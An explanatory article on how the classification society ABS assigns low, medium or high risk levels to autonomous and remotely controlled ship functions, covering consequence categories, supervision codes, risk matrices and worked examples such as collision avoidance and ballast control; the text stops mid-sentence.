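# How classification societies assign risk categories to autonomous and remotely controlled ship functions

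## Ship classification and the control functions being graded

Classification societies set technical rules for ships, check ships against those rules and issue class certificates. For most of their history they dealt with hulls, engines and steering gear, but ships now also carry systems that can steer around traffic, handle a tow line or run engine-room machinery with little human action, and links that let a person ashore do such work remotely. A society grades the risk of each system before deciding how strictly to check it. The grade depends on how much harm a failure could do to people, the ship and the environment, and on whether a person can take back control. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) sets out its procedure for assigning a low, medium or high risk level in *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024).

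### Class rules and the flag State's approval

Ship classification began in 1760, when marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess ships independently before offering cover, as the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) recounts in *Classification societies* (2022). The committee marked each hull A, E, I, O or U and each ship's equipment G, M or B, for good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment letters, giving rise to the mark "A1". Societies have mostly given up such marks, and a ship today is either in class or out of it. IACS members class over 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade. ABS's low, medium and high levels determine how much proof ABS requires and do not rate the quality of the ship.

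To class a new ship, a society reviews the design plans, sends surveyors to the shipyard and to the factories that make key parts, and attends the sea trials. After delivery, the ship enters a five-year cycle of annual, intermediate and renewal surveys. IACS points out that a surveyor may board only once in twelve months and then examines only a sample, and that the society has no control over how the owner crews, runs and maintains the ship in between. A class certificate therefore attests that the ship complies with the society's rules, but does not warrant that it is safe or seaworthy. These limits matter especially for software, which a supplier can change between surveys without leaving any visible mark on the ship. ABS requires owners to submit modifications to autonomous and remotely controlled systems for review.

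Legal authority over a ship's safety lies with its flag State, the country that registers it. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires that country to exercise control over its ships and take the measures needed for safety at sea. Governments agree common requirements, which the industry calls statutory, through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Many flag States lack the surveyors and worldwide reach to inspect their own fleets, so they authorise classification societies to do it for them as "recognised organisations". As IACS explains in *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022), a society then checks a ship against its own rules and, on the State's behalf, against international, regional and national law.

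In practice, classification and statutory certification depend on each other. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised classification society, or national standards of equivalent safety. When a ship loses its class, the flag State generally invalidates its construction and equipment certificates.

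Class approval does not settle the legal position of an autonomous or remotely controlled function. The IMO conventions were developed on the assumption that ships have a crew on board, so some functions need an exemption or an agreed alternative from the flag State. ABS advises owners to consult the flag State early, along with the coastal and port States where the ship will operate. When it gave that advice in 2024, ABS noted that there were no IMO instruments on such functions. IMO has since adopted a code for autonomous ships, in effect from 1 July 2026 according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*.

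ABS gives credit in its risk levels for having an operator who can step in, so a function's grade relies partly on that operator's competence. It leaves the training and qualifications of remote operators to the flag State, which therefore has to judge that competence.

### What a class notation records

A class notation is a code on a ship's class record showing that the ship meets a given set of rules. Some notations are mandatory for a ship's type and service, and an owner may choose others to show that the ship exceeds the ordinary standard. ABS moved its notations for autonomous and remote control functions into the mandatory group in July 2022, when it changed the document behind them from a "Guide" to "Requirements". According to the introduction to its rules (ABS, 2025), a Guide can offer only optional notations and advice, while a Requirements document can be binding. Unlike full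 Rules, a Requirements document does not go through technical committee review.

The two notations are AUTONOMOUS and REMOTE-CON, and a ship must carry the relevant one if it has a permanently installed function of that kind. ABS gives the example AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2). NAV stands for navigation, while OP2 and RO2 are operations supervision levels, which show where the operator is and how closely the operator watches. Here they mean that one person on board and another at a remote location each check the function periodically. The certificate also carries a comment, in this case "Category III", the grade for a function whose failure could cause immediate danger. Neither the notation nor the comment states the low, medium or high level, so readers have to work it out from the supervision codes and the comment.

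Notation codes differ between classification societies. In April 2026, the Japanese society ClassNK gave the container ship Genbu the notation "AUTO-Nav2(All)", which marks a ship with an autonomous navigation system that ClassNK has approved (Marine Link, *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship*, 2026).

A ship keeps its American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) notations for autonomous or remote-control functions only if the owner maintains the systems, passes the surveys, keeps the remote station's certificates current, logs every hardware and software upgrade, and sends ABS any changes to the description of how the ship uses the function.

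### Automatic, autonomous and remote control

ABS grades individual functions, and a ship may have several. A function is a group of tasks needed to operate the ship, for safety of life at sea or to protect the marine environment. ABS sorts functions into eleven categories: navigation, manoeuvring, mooring, docking, propulsion, auxiliary machinery, environmental protection, cargo handling, ballast and trim, industrial processes, and the "autonomous platform". It added the last category in October 2024 for software that coordinates several other functions over a voyage. ABS considers functions outside the list case by case.

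The scheme also covers functions other than navigation, which draws most of the attention. In October 2025, ABS gave approval in principle to VesselWise, a semi-autonomous platform from the HD Hyundai group that coordinates propulsion and auxiliary machinery on gas carriers (ABS, 2025). Approval in principle is a statement that a new design meets the intent of the rules, subject to conditions that the designers must resolve later. Two months later, ABS gave the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean the same type of approval for remote control of floating oil production units (Marine Link, *ABS Approves FPSO Remote Control Functions from Hanwha Ocean*, 2025).

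Much of what ships do without human hands falls outside the scheme because it is automatic, meaning that it follows preset orders under conditions the designers laid down. A simple autopilot holds the heading an officer has set, whatever lies ahead, and a standby pump starts when pressure drops. ABS's *Advisory on Autonomous Functionality* describes an automatic system as one that checks whether an input falls within a set range, carries out the preset action if it does, and otherwise does nothing. An autonomous system compares the input with data from other sensors and stored information, then decides what to do and does it. A collision-avoidance function, for example, has to detect the other ship, work out whether the two will pass too close, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out.

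The ABS operational decision loop has four steps: monitoring, analysis, decision and action. ABS adapted the loop from a model of human information processing by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and uses it to distinguish three levels of system according to who performs each step.

| Level | Monitoring | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | System | System | Human | Human |
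| Semi-autonomous | System | System | System or human | System or human |
| Autonomous | System | System | System | System |

A smart system only advises, and ABS covers it in a separate guide. ABS acknowledges that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous functions is a fine one and, for classification, treats both as autonomous. Its detailed criteria for semi-autonomous functions are narrower than the table, because they require machines to carry out monitoring, analysis and decision, and allow people to take over only the action. A function that proposes three manoeuvres and waits for an officer to pick one could qualify as semi-autonomous under the table but would not under the detailed criteria.

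The boundary between autonomy and plain automation is also unclear. According to the advisory, advanced automation can look like autonomy while it stays within its preset scope, and an autonomous function also acts on its programming. The two differ in how they behave when conditions fall outside the scenarios the designers specified, which is difficult to establish from normal operation.

In a remote control function, a person controls the task in real time from somewhere other than the ship, either on land or on another vessel. A person ashore may also supervise an autonomous function, but that is not remote control, because the machine still runs the control loop and the person only watches and intervenes. ABS calls the supervisor's workplace a "remote operator station" and the workplace of a person who controls a function directly a "remote control station".

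A ship with autonomous or remotely controlled functions may still carry a crew. ABS leaves crew size out of its scheme because it also depends on maintenance, emergencies, other work on board and the law, and it considers fully unmanned vessels case by case. The first autonomous craft that ABS classed under these requirements was the Saildrone Voyager, a ten-metre uncrewed survey vehicle, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *First Marine vehicle classed using ABS autonomous guide* (2023).

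Near-term plans for large merchant ships are more modest. In June 2026, ABS (2026) announced a study with the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipyard HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation-software maker AVIKUS on leaving the bridge of a very large ore carrier unmanned. The bridge would be unmanned only in defined low-risk conditions, such as open ocean, and a crew would remain aboard.

### From the concept of operations to a risk level

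ABS names four things that its risk levels take into account:

- risk factors related to safety, a phrase for which its list of definitions has no entry;
- the possible consequences for the ship's safety and operations if the function fails or underperforms;
- the possible effect on the function when a connected system fails, such as power, networks or sensors (ABS calls these "associated" systems);
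- the operator's ability to regain control of the function and the ship after a failure.

ABS assigns the risk level from a table with two inputs, the consequence category (I to III) and the operations supervision level. The supervision level is an indirect measure of the operator's ability to regain control, because it records where the operator is and how often they monitor the function, but not how quickly they could act. The table does not include failures in connected systems. ABS covers these in a separate risk assessment, where the applicant must show that the ship will not become uncontrollable if the function fails, if another failure affects it or if a foreseeable hazard occurs.

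Grading a control function starts with the concept of operations, a document that sets out how, where and under whose supervision the ship will use the function. It defines the operational envelope (the conditions in which the function is designed and approved to work) and describes how the system responds outside it. It also covers alarms, the operator's qualifications, and when the operator must take over. Both inputs to the risk level draw on this document, so a vague one weakens every later step.

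The applicant uses the draft to assign the function a consequence category and a supervision level, then looks up the risk category level in the table. In ABS's navigation example, periodic supervision and consequence Category III give a medium level. The level determines which technical requirements apply, for instance to networks, power supplies and software testing. The risk assessment is done in the same phase of the project, and its results also shape the design.

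ABS verifies individual pieces of equipment first, then the links between systems, and finally the whole function in its intended environment or a close simulation of it. The applicant then submits the final concept of operations for approval. Throughout the ship's life, the owner must assess the effects of a software patch, a new data source or a cut in staffing before making the change, and must repeat the risk assessment if the change alters its scope.

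### Who assigns the level and who checks it

ABS calls the company that runs the ship the "vessel operator", as distinct from the "operator", the qualified person who supervises or controls a function. The vessel operator leads most of the process. The function integrator, the firm that makes the separate systems work together, leads the tasks that are mainly assembly and trials.

| Stage | Who leads | ABS's part |
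|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and choosing the function | Vessel operator | Supports |
| Function description and concept of operations | Vessel operator | Verifies |
| Risk level and risk assessment | Vessel operator | Verifies |
| Overall system architecture | Function integrator | Verifies |
| Design of the individual systems | Vessel operator | Verifies |
| Installation, integration and trials | Function integrator | Verifies |
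| Entry into service | Vessel operator | Validates |
| Operation and maintenance | Vessel operator | Verifies |

ABS offers this split as a suggestion that may not suit every project. The third line is the most delicate because the company that proposes the risk level must also meet the requirements that come with it. A lower level brings lighter requirements, so the company has a reason to describe a failure as less urgent, or a watch as closer, than it will be in service. ABS's review guards against this, but it depends on information that is largely held only by the company and its suppliers.

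The ore-carrier study divides the work similarly. Polaris will supply data from real crew operations, including crew response times, and AVIKUS will define how the navigation system will operate. The shipyard will work out the design changes, and ABS will independently review the concept and identify gaps against current regulations.

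## Grading the consequence of a failure

ABS gives every autonomous or remotely controlled function a consequence category, which depends on whether the function's failure could create danger and how soon.

| Consequence category | If the function fails | Typical functions |
|---|---|---|
| I | Failure will not lead to a dangerous situation | Functions related to non-essential services |
| II | Failure could eventually lead to a dangerous situation | Functions that keep the ship in normal operating and habitable condition |
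| III | Failure could immediately lead to a dangerous situation | Functions that maintain propulsion and steering; vessel safety functions |

In every row, danger to human safety, the safety of the vessel or the environment is enough on its own.

### The source of the wording

ABS took these definitions almost word for word from Unified Requirement E22, which deals with shipboard computers. A Unified Requirement is a technical rule that the members of IACS agree to write into their own rules as a common minimum. The ABS table dates from August 2022 and matches the revision of E22 then in force, IACS's *On Board Use and Application of Computer based systems* (2016).

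The current text, IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), applies to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024. It extended Category III to failures that could immediately lead to "dangerous or catastrophic" situations. The Polish Register of Shipping's *Computer Based Systems* (2024) repeats the new definitions, including the added words. ABS brought E22's software and hardware requirements into its own document in October 2024 but did not change its consequence table. The difference in wording has little practical effect, because a catastrophic situation is also dangerous and the shorter definition already covered it. IACS did not create a fourth category for catastrophes, which would have made the grade reflect the scale of the harm.

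### Time, scale and likelihood

Categories I and II differ in whether a failure can lead to danger at all. Category I requires that it "will not", so an applicant claiming it has to show that the failure does not lead to danger even after a long delay.

Categories II and III cover the same dangers and differ only in how soon a failure could lead to them. Category III applies when the danger could follow immediately. In its 2016 text, for example, IACS put systems that detect bilge water and control the pumps in Category II, since water collects in the bottom of a hull in ordinary service and the crew can deal with it in due course. It put systems for detecting and fighting flooding in Category III.

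ABS gives no number of minutes or hours for "immediately" or "eventually", and its list of definitions includes neither word. It is more exact about alarms, and its *Guidance Notes on Response Time Analysis for Programmable Electronic Alarm Systems* (2018) explains how designers can show that alarms from Category III computer systems meet their deadlines under worst-case conditions. ABS sets no such deadline to separate the consequence categories, so the applicant and the ABS reviewer have to agree on where the line falls.

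The number of people at risk does not affect the category. A failure that could injure one deckhand within seconds belongs in Category III, while one that could sink a crowded ship after two days belongs in Category II. ABS does not explain why it ranks urgency above scale. A likely reason is that a crew with two days to act can make repairs, call a tug or leave the ship. The drawback is that a Category II grade does not indicate how bad the outcome would be if nobody stepped in.

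ABS defines risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by the consequence of its outcome, but the consequence category also leaves out frequency. The supervision level, the other input to the risk level, does not measure it either. A function that fails every month therefore gets the same category as one that fails once in thirty years, if the consequences are the same. There is a case for leaving frequency out, because new software has no service record from which to estimate a failure rate, and an optimistic estimate would lead to lighter checks. However, making a function much more reliable does not change its grade. The concept of operations has to state the expected reliability, and the separate risk assessment may use numerical methods.

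Leaving out frequency also makes the word "could" hard to apply. ABS notes that one event can have many outcomes, from trivial to catastrophic, depending on other conditions. It does not say how improbable an outcome must be before an applicant may disregard it.

### Computer systems and functions

IACS and ABS use nearly the same wording to grade different things. IACS grades a computer-based system, meaning a programmable device or a linked set of them, and for this purpose it treats whatever one supplier delivers as one system. ABS grades a function, which may be performed by a single system or depend on several. Collision avoidance, for example, might use cameras from one maker, decision software from another and steering controls from a third. Under IACS's E22, each of these systems within its scope would have its own category, whereas ABS would assign one category to the function they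 perform together.

E22 also excludes computer systems that statutory regulations already cover. IACS's examples are the navigation and radio equipment that SOLAS requires and the loading computer that calculates a ship's stability. Much of the equipment that an autonomous navigation function relies on is therefore outside E22, but ABS still assigns a consequence category to the function as a whole.

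A system's category can depend on how it is used. IACS lists closed-circuit television as an example of Category I, along with cabin security and entertainment. On a remotely supervised ship, however, cameras may be the operator's main view of the sea. ABS requires a live visual feed at a remote operator station unless seeing the operation would not improve safety. A camera system that provides this feed does not fit Category I, because losing it could lead to danger. IACS allows for such cases by treating its examples as guidance only and requiring a separate decision for each vessel. The systems integrator, normally the shipyard, tells the supplier the category, and the classification society may require a risk assessment to verify it.

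ABS uses the same numerals for consequence categories and computer system categories, but it sets a function's software requirements by risk level rather than consequence category. A function in consequence Category I can therefore have to meet the documentation requirements for a Category II computer system.

### Three functions put through the test

Few functions fall into Category I, because ABS counts only necessary tasks as functions and most of those are essential. One candidate is an autonomous maintenance planner that reads the running hours of machinery, decides which routine jobs are due and issues work orders. IACS lists maintenance support systems in its own Category I. If the planner stops, the engineers return to a fixed schedule, so the function is Category I as long as separate alarms still protect the engines. If the crew relied on the planner to warn them of a failing engine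 bearing, a missed warning could eventually lead to a loss of propulsion, and the function would belong in Category II.

*Ballast control.* Ships pump seawater into and out of ballast tanks to stay upright, float at the right depth and limit the strain on the hull. ABS does not assign ballast functions a consequence category. In 2016, IACS listed remote control of ballast valves as typically Category II. Its 2023 list of examples, which is not exhaustive, omits ballast. The test supports Category II for a ship at sea. If ballast control fails with the tanks settled, the water stays where it is. Trouble develops later, as the ship burns fuel from some tanks and cannot move ballast to compensate.

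*Collision detection and avoidance.* ABS gives this function Category III in its example of a class record. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each get half a nautical mile closer every minute. If the function fails when the other ship is two nautical miles away, four minutes remain, and a large ship needs part of that time to turn. In an empty ocean the same failure might do no harm for hours, but the ABS example includes no condition about traffic. The grade makes sense only if it reflects a moment when failure would be dangerous rather than the voyage as a whole.

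### Grades that depend on the situation

If the worst moment sets the grade, ballast control is harder to place. During cargo work, a ballast function may have to pump continually to offset weight that cranes put down on one side of the ship. If it stops and the cranes carry on, the ship heels (leans to one side). For small angles, naval architects calculate the heel as

tan(heel angle) = (w × d) / (Δ × GM)

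where w is the unbalanced weight, d its distance from the ship's centreline, Δ the ship's total weight and GM the metacentric height, a measure of how strongly the ship resists heeling. Take a ship of 30,000 tonnes with a GM of 1.5 metres. Twenty containers of 25 tonnes each, stacked 12 metres off the centreline, give 6,000 / 45,000, or a heel of nearly 8 degrees. With half the GM, the heel is about 15 degrees. The harm would build up over the time it takes to load the containers, and the crane drivers could stop. Whether danger to the people working on deck then follows "immediately" or "eventually" is open to argument.

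The consequence of losing propulsion depends even more on the situation. A ship that loses its engine fifty nautical miles from land and drifts at two knots has about a day before it can run aground, unless heavy weather endangers it sooner. In a narrow channel, a ship moving at ten knots that veers 20 degrees off course reaches a bank 150 metres to the side in about 85 seconds. ABS lists maintaining propulsion and steering as typical of Category III and does not distinguish between open water and narrow channels, so the cautious grade applies in both.

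The rules give less help with ballast and other functions that the table does not name. ABS requires the concept of operations to describe the phases of the voyage and the modes of operation. It assigns a category to each function on each vessel, but does not tell applicants whether to grade each phase separately or use the most dangerous one. IACS came closer to addressing this in 2016, when it made the exact category depend on a risk assessment "for all operational scenarios". Its 2023 text omits this phrase and instead requires the category to suit the specific vessel. This accounts for differences between ships, but does not expressly address changing conditions on the same ship.

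An applicant can either grade the function for the most dangerous phase in which it will run or narrow its operating envelope, for example by allowing autonomous ballasting only at sea and leaving the crew to control the pumps during cargo work. In the second case, the Category II grade holds only while the ship keeps to that limit.

Both approaches still require judgement. The loss of almost any function would be immediately dangerous at some conceivable moment, so a reviewer who counted every such moment would put almost nothing in Category II. IACS places ballast valves in Category II, which suggests that the societies do not count every such moment.

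### Functions that run but decide badly

ABS intends its risk levels to cover under-performance as well as failure, but the consequence table mentions only failure. ABS defines failure as the loss of the ability to perform the intended function and does not define under-performance. This gap matters most for autonomous functions, which can make poor choices while all their equipment works. For example, a collision-avoidance function might mistake a tug and the barge it is towing for two unconnected vessels and steer between them, across the tow line, even though its sensors, computers and steering controls all work and no fault alarm sounds.

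On a broad reading, this is a failure, because the function was meant to keep the ship clear of others and could not do so in that encounter. ABS's definition of failure causes supports this reading. It includes circumstances of design as well as of manufacture and maintenance, so a function can fail without anything breaking.

A narrower reading of "failure" is also possible. A function that could never recognise a tow has not lost that ability, and one bad decision among thousands of good ones hardly shows that the function can no longer do its job. Much then depends on how the applicant describes the intended function. If the concept of operations specifies that the function will keep a set distance from all traffic, the encounter with the tug is plainly a failure, but if it specifies only that the function will choose manoeuvres from sensor data, the function worked as described.

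For collision avoidance, the choice of reading does not change the grade, which is already Category III. It can matter for functions such as ballast control, which are harmless when they stop but not when they act wrongly. On the 30,000-tonne ship, wrongly pumping 250 tonnes from a tank on one side to a tank 24 metres away on the other produces the same heel of nearly 8 degrees. A pump that moves 1,000 tonnes an hour would do this in 15 minutes. Loss of ballast control at sea supports Category II, while this mistake makes a case for Category III. An outage is also easier to detect automatically than a wrong decision, which may look like normal pumping until the ship begins to lean. An applicant who wants the grade to reflect this hazard has to count harmful action as a form of failure, and ABS's definitions do not clearly require that.

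The same problem arises with cyberattacks. IACS's *UR E26* (2023), the Unified Requirement on the cyber resilience of ships, refers to the E22 categories, which IACS bases on the consequences of a system failure. But an attacker may prefer to keep a system running and feed it false data.

ABS has other ways to catch bad decisions. Its risk assessment must cover operational hazards and the function's interactions with other vessels. For functions that use data-driven models, ABS also reviews how the developer tested the model and will monitor it in service. But in the risk assessment, ABS tests whether the ship stays controllable, and a ship steering steadily towards a tow line is still controllable if somebody notices in time.

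ABS also lets the applicant choose the method, as long as it suits the function. MarineLink's *ABS Approves Framework for Autonomous Navigation Lifecycle Management* (2025) describes a Japanese framework for autonomous navigation whose developers used System-Theoretic Process Analysis. This method is used to find commands that would be unsafe in a given situation even when every component works as designed, so it is well suited to analysing under-performance. ABS assessed the framework under its requirements for autonomous functions and gave it approval in principle.

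Such an analysis can improve the design, but ABS's risk categorisation rules have no explicit step for raising the consequence category based on its findings. IACS provides one for computer systems by allowing a society that doubts a category to order a risk assessment to determine it.

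## Grading the operator's ability to regain control

The second input to ABS's risk level is the operations supervision level. ABS uses six codes, each combining one of two locations with one of three degrees of attention.

| Attention required | Operator on board | Operator at a remote location |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous: without interruption while the function runs | OP1 | RO1 |
| Periodic: at set intervals | OP2 | RO2 |
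| As needed: when the system notifies the operator, or in certain modes of operation | OP3 | RO3 |

The codes treat all remote locations alike. An operator in an escort boat 200 metres away gets the same code as one in an office on another continent, although the person in the boat can see the ship and might be able to board it.

The as-needed levels combine two different arrangements. In one, the operator waits for a notification and can help only if the system detects that something is wrong. In the other, the company requires the operator to watch during certain modes, such as entering port, so the operator knows in advance when to pay attention and does not depend on an alarm.

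### Reading the codes

One function can have both an onboard and a remote level, as in ABS's example AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2), where two people check periodically. ABS lists OP3 and RO3 as typical of fully autonomous functions, and any level except RO3 as typical of semi-autonomous ones. OP2 and RO2 therefore suggest a semi-autonomous function, though ABS does not present these pairings as a strict rule.

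The notation does not show how the two operators share the work. If each checks the function once an hour, someone looks at it every 30 minutes when they stagger their checks evenly, but only once an hour when they check at the same time. The notation also does not show which operator should act first when something goes wrong.

ABS (2021) awarded its first notation for remotely controlled navigation, REMOTE-CON (NAV, OP1), to the Maju 510, a harbour tug in Singapore. In a trial that April, an operator had controlled the tug from a laboratory at the city's Maritime and Port Authority. The OP1 code means that someone on board supervised continuously, but the notation has no code for the remote operator.

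ABS's *Autonomous and Remote-Control Notations* (2021) lists the REMOTE-CON notation with only a function category in brackets. By the August 2022 edition, ABS had added the supervision level to the format. Its current risk table has no entry for a remote control function without a remote operator, so a similar arrangement would now also need an RO level.

ABS expected the tug's next trials, of autonomous collision avoidance, to be supervised remotely. When ABS later gave the tug its first AUTONOMOUS notation, it reported that a tug master on board had supervised the tests. The supervisor's location affects the code, because a remote supervisor has an RO level and one on board has an OP level.

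### Attention in place of response time

An operator's ability to regain control depends on how soon they notice the problem, how long they need to understand it and take the controls, and how quickly the ship then responds. The attention part of the code mainly concerns how soon the operator notices, and the location part gives only a rough idea of what the operator could do. ABS does not measure these times when it assigns the level, and it sets no maximum for them. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeover times of more than 20 seconds looked likely even in simplified scenarios.

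The periodic levels are the clearest example of how much supervision can vary under a single code. The company that runs the ship sets the interval between checks, decides how to make sure they happen, and records both in the concept of operations. ABS sets no upper limit on the interval, so a navigation function that an officer checks every five minutes and one checked every two hours are both OP2. At 15 knots, a ship covers 1.25 nautical miles between checks in the first case and 30 in the second.

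Simple arithmetic shows what this does to the chance of recovery. Suppose that a function fails without setting off an alarm, and that the failure is equally likely at any moment between two checks. Let T be the interval between checks, D the response deadline (the time left after the failure before a human can no longer prevent harm) and r the time the operator needs to take over once they look. If D − r is shorter than T, the chance that a check comes early enough is

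chance = (D − r) / T

In the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on, D is four minutes. If the operator needs one minute to take over, checking every five minutes gives a 60% chance of catching the failure in time, and checking every two hours gives a 2.5% chance. The grade is the same in both cases. A working alarm improves the odds considerably because the operator doesn't have to wait for the next check, but a bad decision may not trigger the alarm.

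For autonomous functions at every level, ABS requires someone to be at the operator station throughout the "designated periods of operation". An operator supervising periodically may therefore look away from the function but may not leave the station during those periods. ABS does not say whether the designated periods must cover the whole time the function runs.

ABS also reviews the concept of operations and can object to an interval it finds too long. This review is the main safeguard, because a company has no reason under the code to choose a short interval. A longer interval frees the operator for other work without changing the supervision level.

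The code also doesn't address workload. A remote operator might supervise several ships, but *Foundation models on the bridge* reports no known published demonstration that one person can do this reliably in realistic conditions. ABS requires the concept of operations to describe how many people work at the remote location and what each of them does. A reviewer could use that description to question whether an operator supervising four ships is giving each one continuous attention, but ABS sets no limit on how many ships one operator may supervise.

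### Duties that apply at every level

ABS requires that the operator of an autonomous function be able to intervene, override it and take over whenever they think it necessary, and to regain control "at all times". This requirement is the same at OP1 and RO3, and for low-risk and high-risk functions. ABS thus makes the possibility of takeover a condition of approval and uses the supervision level to grade how closely somebody is watching. IMO's code for autonomous ships is similar. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*, onboard and remote crew should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it if required.

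ABS also requires the applicant to assess what would happen if the operator tried and failed to regain control, and to reduce the harm. For example, the computer that steers the ship might keep sending commands after the officer has taken the wheel. A designer could deal with this by fitting a switch that disconnects the computer from the steering gear.

The concept of operations must set out a procedure for transferring control, as well as the conditions for stepping in. ABS also requires every operator station to show which system currently has control of the function. Without this, an officer on the bridge and an operator ashore could both see the ship start to turn and each assume the other had ordered it.

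ABS leaves it to the applicant's procedures to establish who takes priority if two operators try to take control at once, and who should take over in a given situation. In *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*, Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025) argue that ambiguity about how control passes between shore operators, navigation systems and crew is a new risk to safe navigation. They reviewed guidelines for autonomous ships, including ABS's 2022 edition, and then surveyed captains and researchers. From the guidelines they drew 11 situations in which control should change hands, with a suggested person or system to take over in each, and an order of priority among them. Their framework could help an applicant write a transfer procedure, but it is based on documents and expert opinion, and a procedure that looks clear in writing may still fail in a real handover.

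ABS requires the operator to have either a direct line of sight to the operation or a live video feed. If the video fails partly or completely, the operator must have a backup that demonstrably supports their awareness and decisions. For navigation, radar might fill part of that role. ABS might waive the visual requirement for functions such as running a ballast pump, where pressure and flow readings are more informative than video. Remote operators also need audible and visual alarms and a "sufficient" awareness of what the function is doing. How much is sufficient depends on the operation, and ABS gives no general test.

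During trials, an ABS surveyor confirms that the operator can take manual control and that control can pass between the ship and the remote station. ABS does not require anyone to time these tests. The applicant writes the test procedures and acceptance criteria, which ABS reviews, and could include a time limit. Without one, a surveyor watching a prepared operator take the controls would learn that the switch works, but little about how long an operator busy with something else would need.

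ABS comes closest to a rule about time in its requirements for backup power. If a remote operator station ashore loses its supply, its batteries must last long enough for the function to stop safely and for control to pass to the operator. The applicant must submit calculations, which means estimating how long a handover takes. That estimate determines the battery size but does not affect the supervision level. ABS also expects remote operators to meet requirements for "timeliness of response" but gives no figure.

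### Who takes over from a remote operator

A supervisor may have to take control back from a machine. A remote controller already has control but can lose it if the communication link or the remote station fails, and somebody or something on the ship then has to take over.

For remote control, ABS requires a constantly staffed station and a designated operator who can monitor the operation at all times and control it in real time. It does not repeat its requirement for autonomous functions that the operator be able to regain control. Instead, the ship must be able to reach a fallback state, through duplicate systems or other means. This is a stable condition that the ship enters when the function can no longer continue safely. The batteries at a shore control station must last long enough to pass control to an operator on board or bring the ship to that state.

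An onboard back-up operator is optional. ABS says the owner "may" designate one to intervene and regain control, and the notation shows whether the owner has done so. REMOTE-CON (NAV, OP2, RO2) means that a person on board also supervises the remotely controlled navigation periodically. REMOTE-CON (NAV, RO2) has no onboard code, so nobody on board is assigned to supervise that function, although the ship may have a crew. A back-up operator also needs to know what is happening, and ABS requires monitoring and alarm displays on the ship as well as at the remote control station. An alarm must also sound on board if the shore station loses power.

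The attention levels fit remote control less well than autonomous functions. In ABS's own example, REMOTE-CON (NAV, RO2), a remote operator navigates the ship in real time but supervises it only periodically. ABS's explanation of the version with an onboard operator is no clearer, because the phrase "continuous periodic supervision" combines two levels that ABS defines separately.

One way to read the example is that ABS requires the remote operator to be *able* to monitor and control the function at all times, but not to do so continuously. This works for a task such as opening a valve a few times a day but is hard to apply to steering. If the supervisor of an autonomous navigation function looks away, the system keeps monitoring traffic and can change course, whereas if a remote operator who is steering the ship looks away, nobody is doing that work unless the ship has some other automatic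 system or a back-up operator on watch. RO2 can therefore describe either a gap in supervision or a gap in control, depending on the ship.

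## Combining the two grades in a risk matrix

Once a function has a consequence category and a supervision level, the applicant looks up its risk category level in a matrix, a table with one grade along each side. ABS has one matrix for autonomous functions and another for remote control functions. Together they have 81 cells, of which 36 are low, 35 medium and 10 high. Many cells repeat, so four rows are enough to show both matrices.

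| Who supervises the function | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on board, continuously (OP1) | Low | Low | Low |
| Someone on board, periodically or as needed (OP2 or OP3) | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Nobody on board; someone remote, continuously (RO1) | Medium if autonomous, low if remote control | Medium | High |
| Nobody on board; someone remote, periodically or as needed (RO2 or RO3) | Medium | High | High |

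"Nobody on board" means the company has not assigned anyone on board to supervise the function, although the ship may have a full crew. The rows for onboard supervision apply with or without a remote operator. The matrix shows High only where all supervision is remote. It has no cell for a function that nobody supervises, because ABS requires the owner to designate an operator for every function.

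### Collision avoidance under three kinds of watch

A collision avoidance function detects other ships and changes course to avoid them. ABS puts it in consequence Category III. If an officer on the bridge supervises the function continuously, the supervision level is OP1 and the risk level is low. If the officer checks it only at set intervals, the supervision level is OP2 and the risk level is medium. If someone supervises it from an office ashore, the risk level is high, even if they do so continuously.

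The software, sensors and steering gear are the same in all three cases, so the owner could move the function from low to high risk by changing only the staffing. ABS's checks for the low level would then not be thorough enough for how the ship operates. ABS therefore requires the owner to submit any change in human involvement for review.

The matrix can also give awkward results when the watch varies during a voyage. In the ore-carrier study with Polaris Shipping, the bridge would be unmanned only in low-risk conditions such as open ocean. An officer on call elsewhere on the ship would probably count as as-needed supervision, which would make collision avoidance medium risk. Near the coast, with an officer watching continuously, it would be low risk. If ABS graded the two conditions separately, collision avoidance would therefore get the higher risk level in the open ocean. This happens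 because neither input includes frequency, so the low chance of meeting another ship does not reduce the risk level.

### Ballast control and the boundary between Categories II and III

Ballast control fits Category II at sea, but there is a case for Category III during cargo work. The choice affects the risk level only if the sole supervisor is a remote operator who watches continuously, in which case the level is medium in Category II and high in Category III. Otherwise, the level is low with continuous supervision on board, medium with periodic or as-needed supervision on board, and high with only periodic or as-needed remote supervision.

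The two matrices contain 27 combinations of operator location and attention. Moving from Category I to Category II changes the risk level in 19 of them, while moving from Category II to Category III changes it in only two.

The vagueness of "immediately" and "eventually" matters less on a ship where a crew member supervises the function, because an applicant and a reviewer who disagree about those words will still arrive at the same risk level. The drawback is that a function whose failure could cause a collision within minutes gets the same level as one whose failure would take days to cause trouble. The consequence category still goes on the class certificate as a comment, but it doesn't affect how strictly ABS checks the function.

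An applicant who wants lighter requirements therefore has more to gain from arguing that a function belongs in Category I. For example, an autonomous maintenance planner that the engineers check once a day is low risk in Category I and medium risk in Category II, so its risk level depends on whether the crew would rely on it to warn them of a failing bearing.

### Periodic and as-needed supervision

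Periodic and as-needed supervision give the same risk level in every cell, whether the operator is on board or remote. The effect of rating them the same depends on how good the alarms are and how often the operator checks.

Let a be the share of failures that set off an alarm early enough for the operator to act, and c the chance that a scheduled check catches one of the others in time. An operator who only waits for alarms catches a share a. An operator who has the same alarms and also makes scheduled checks catches

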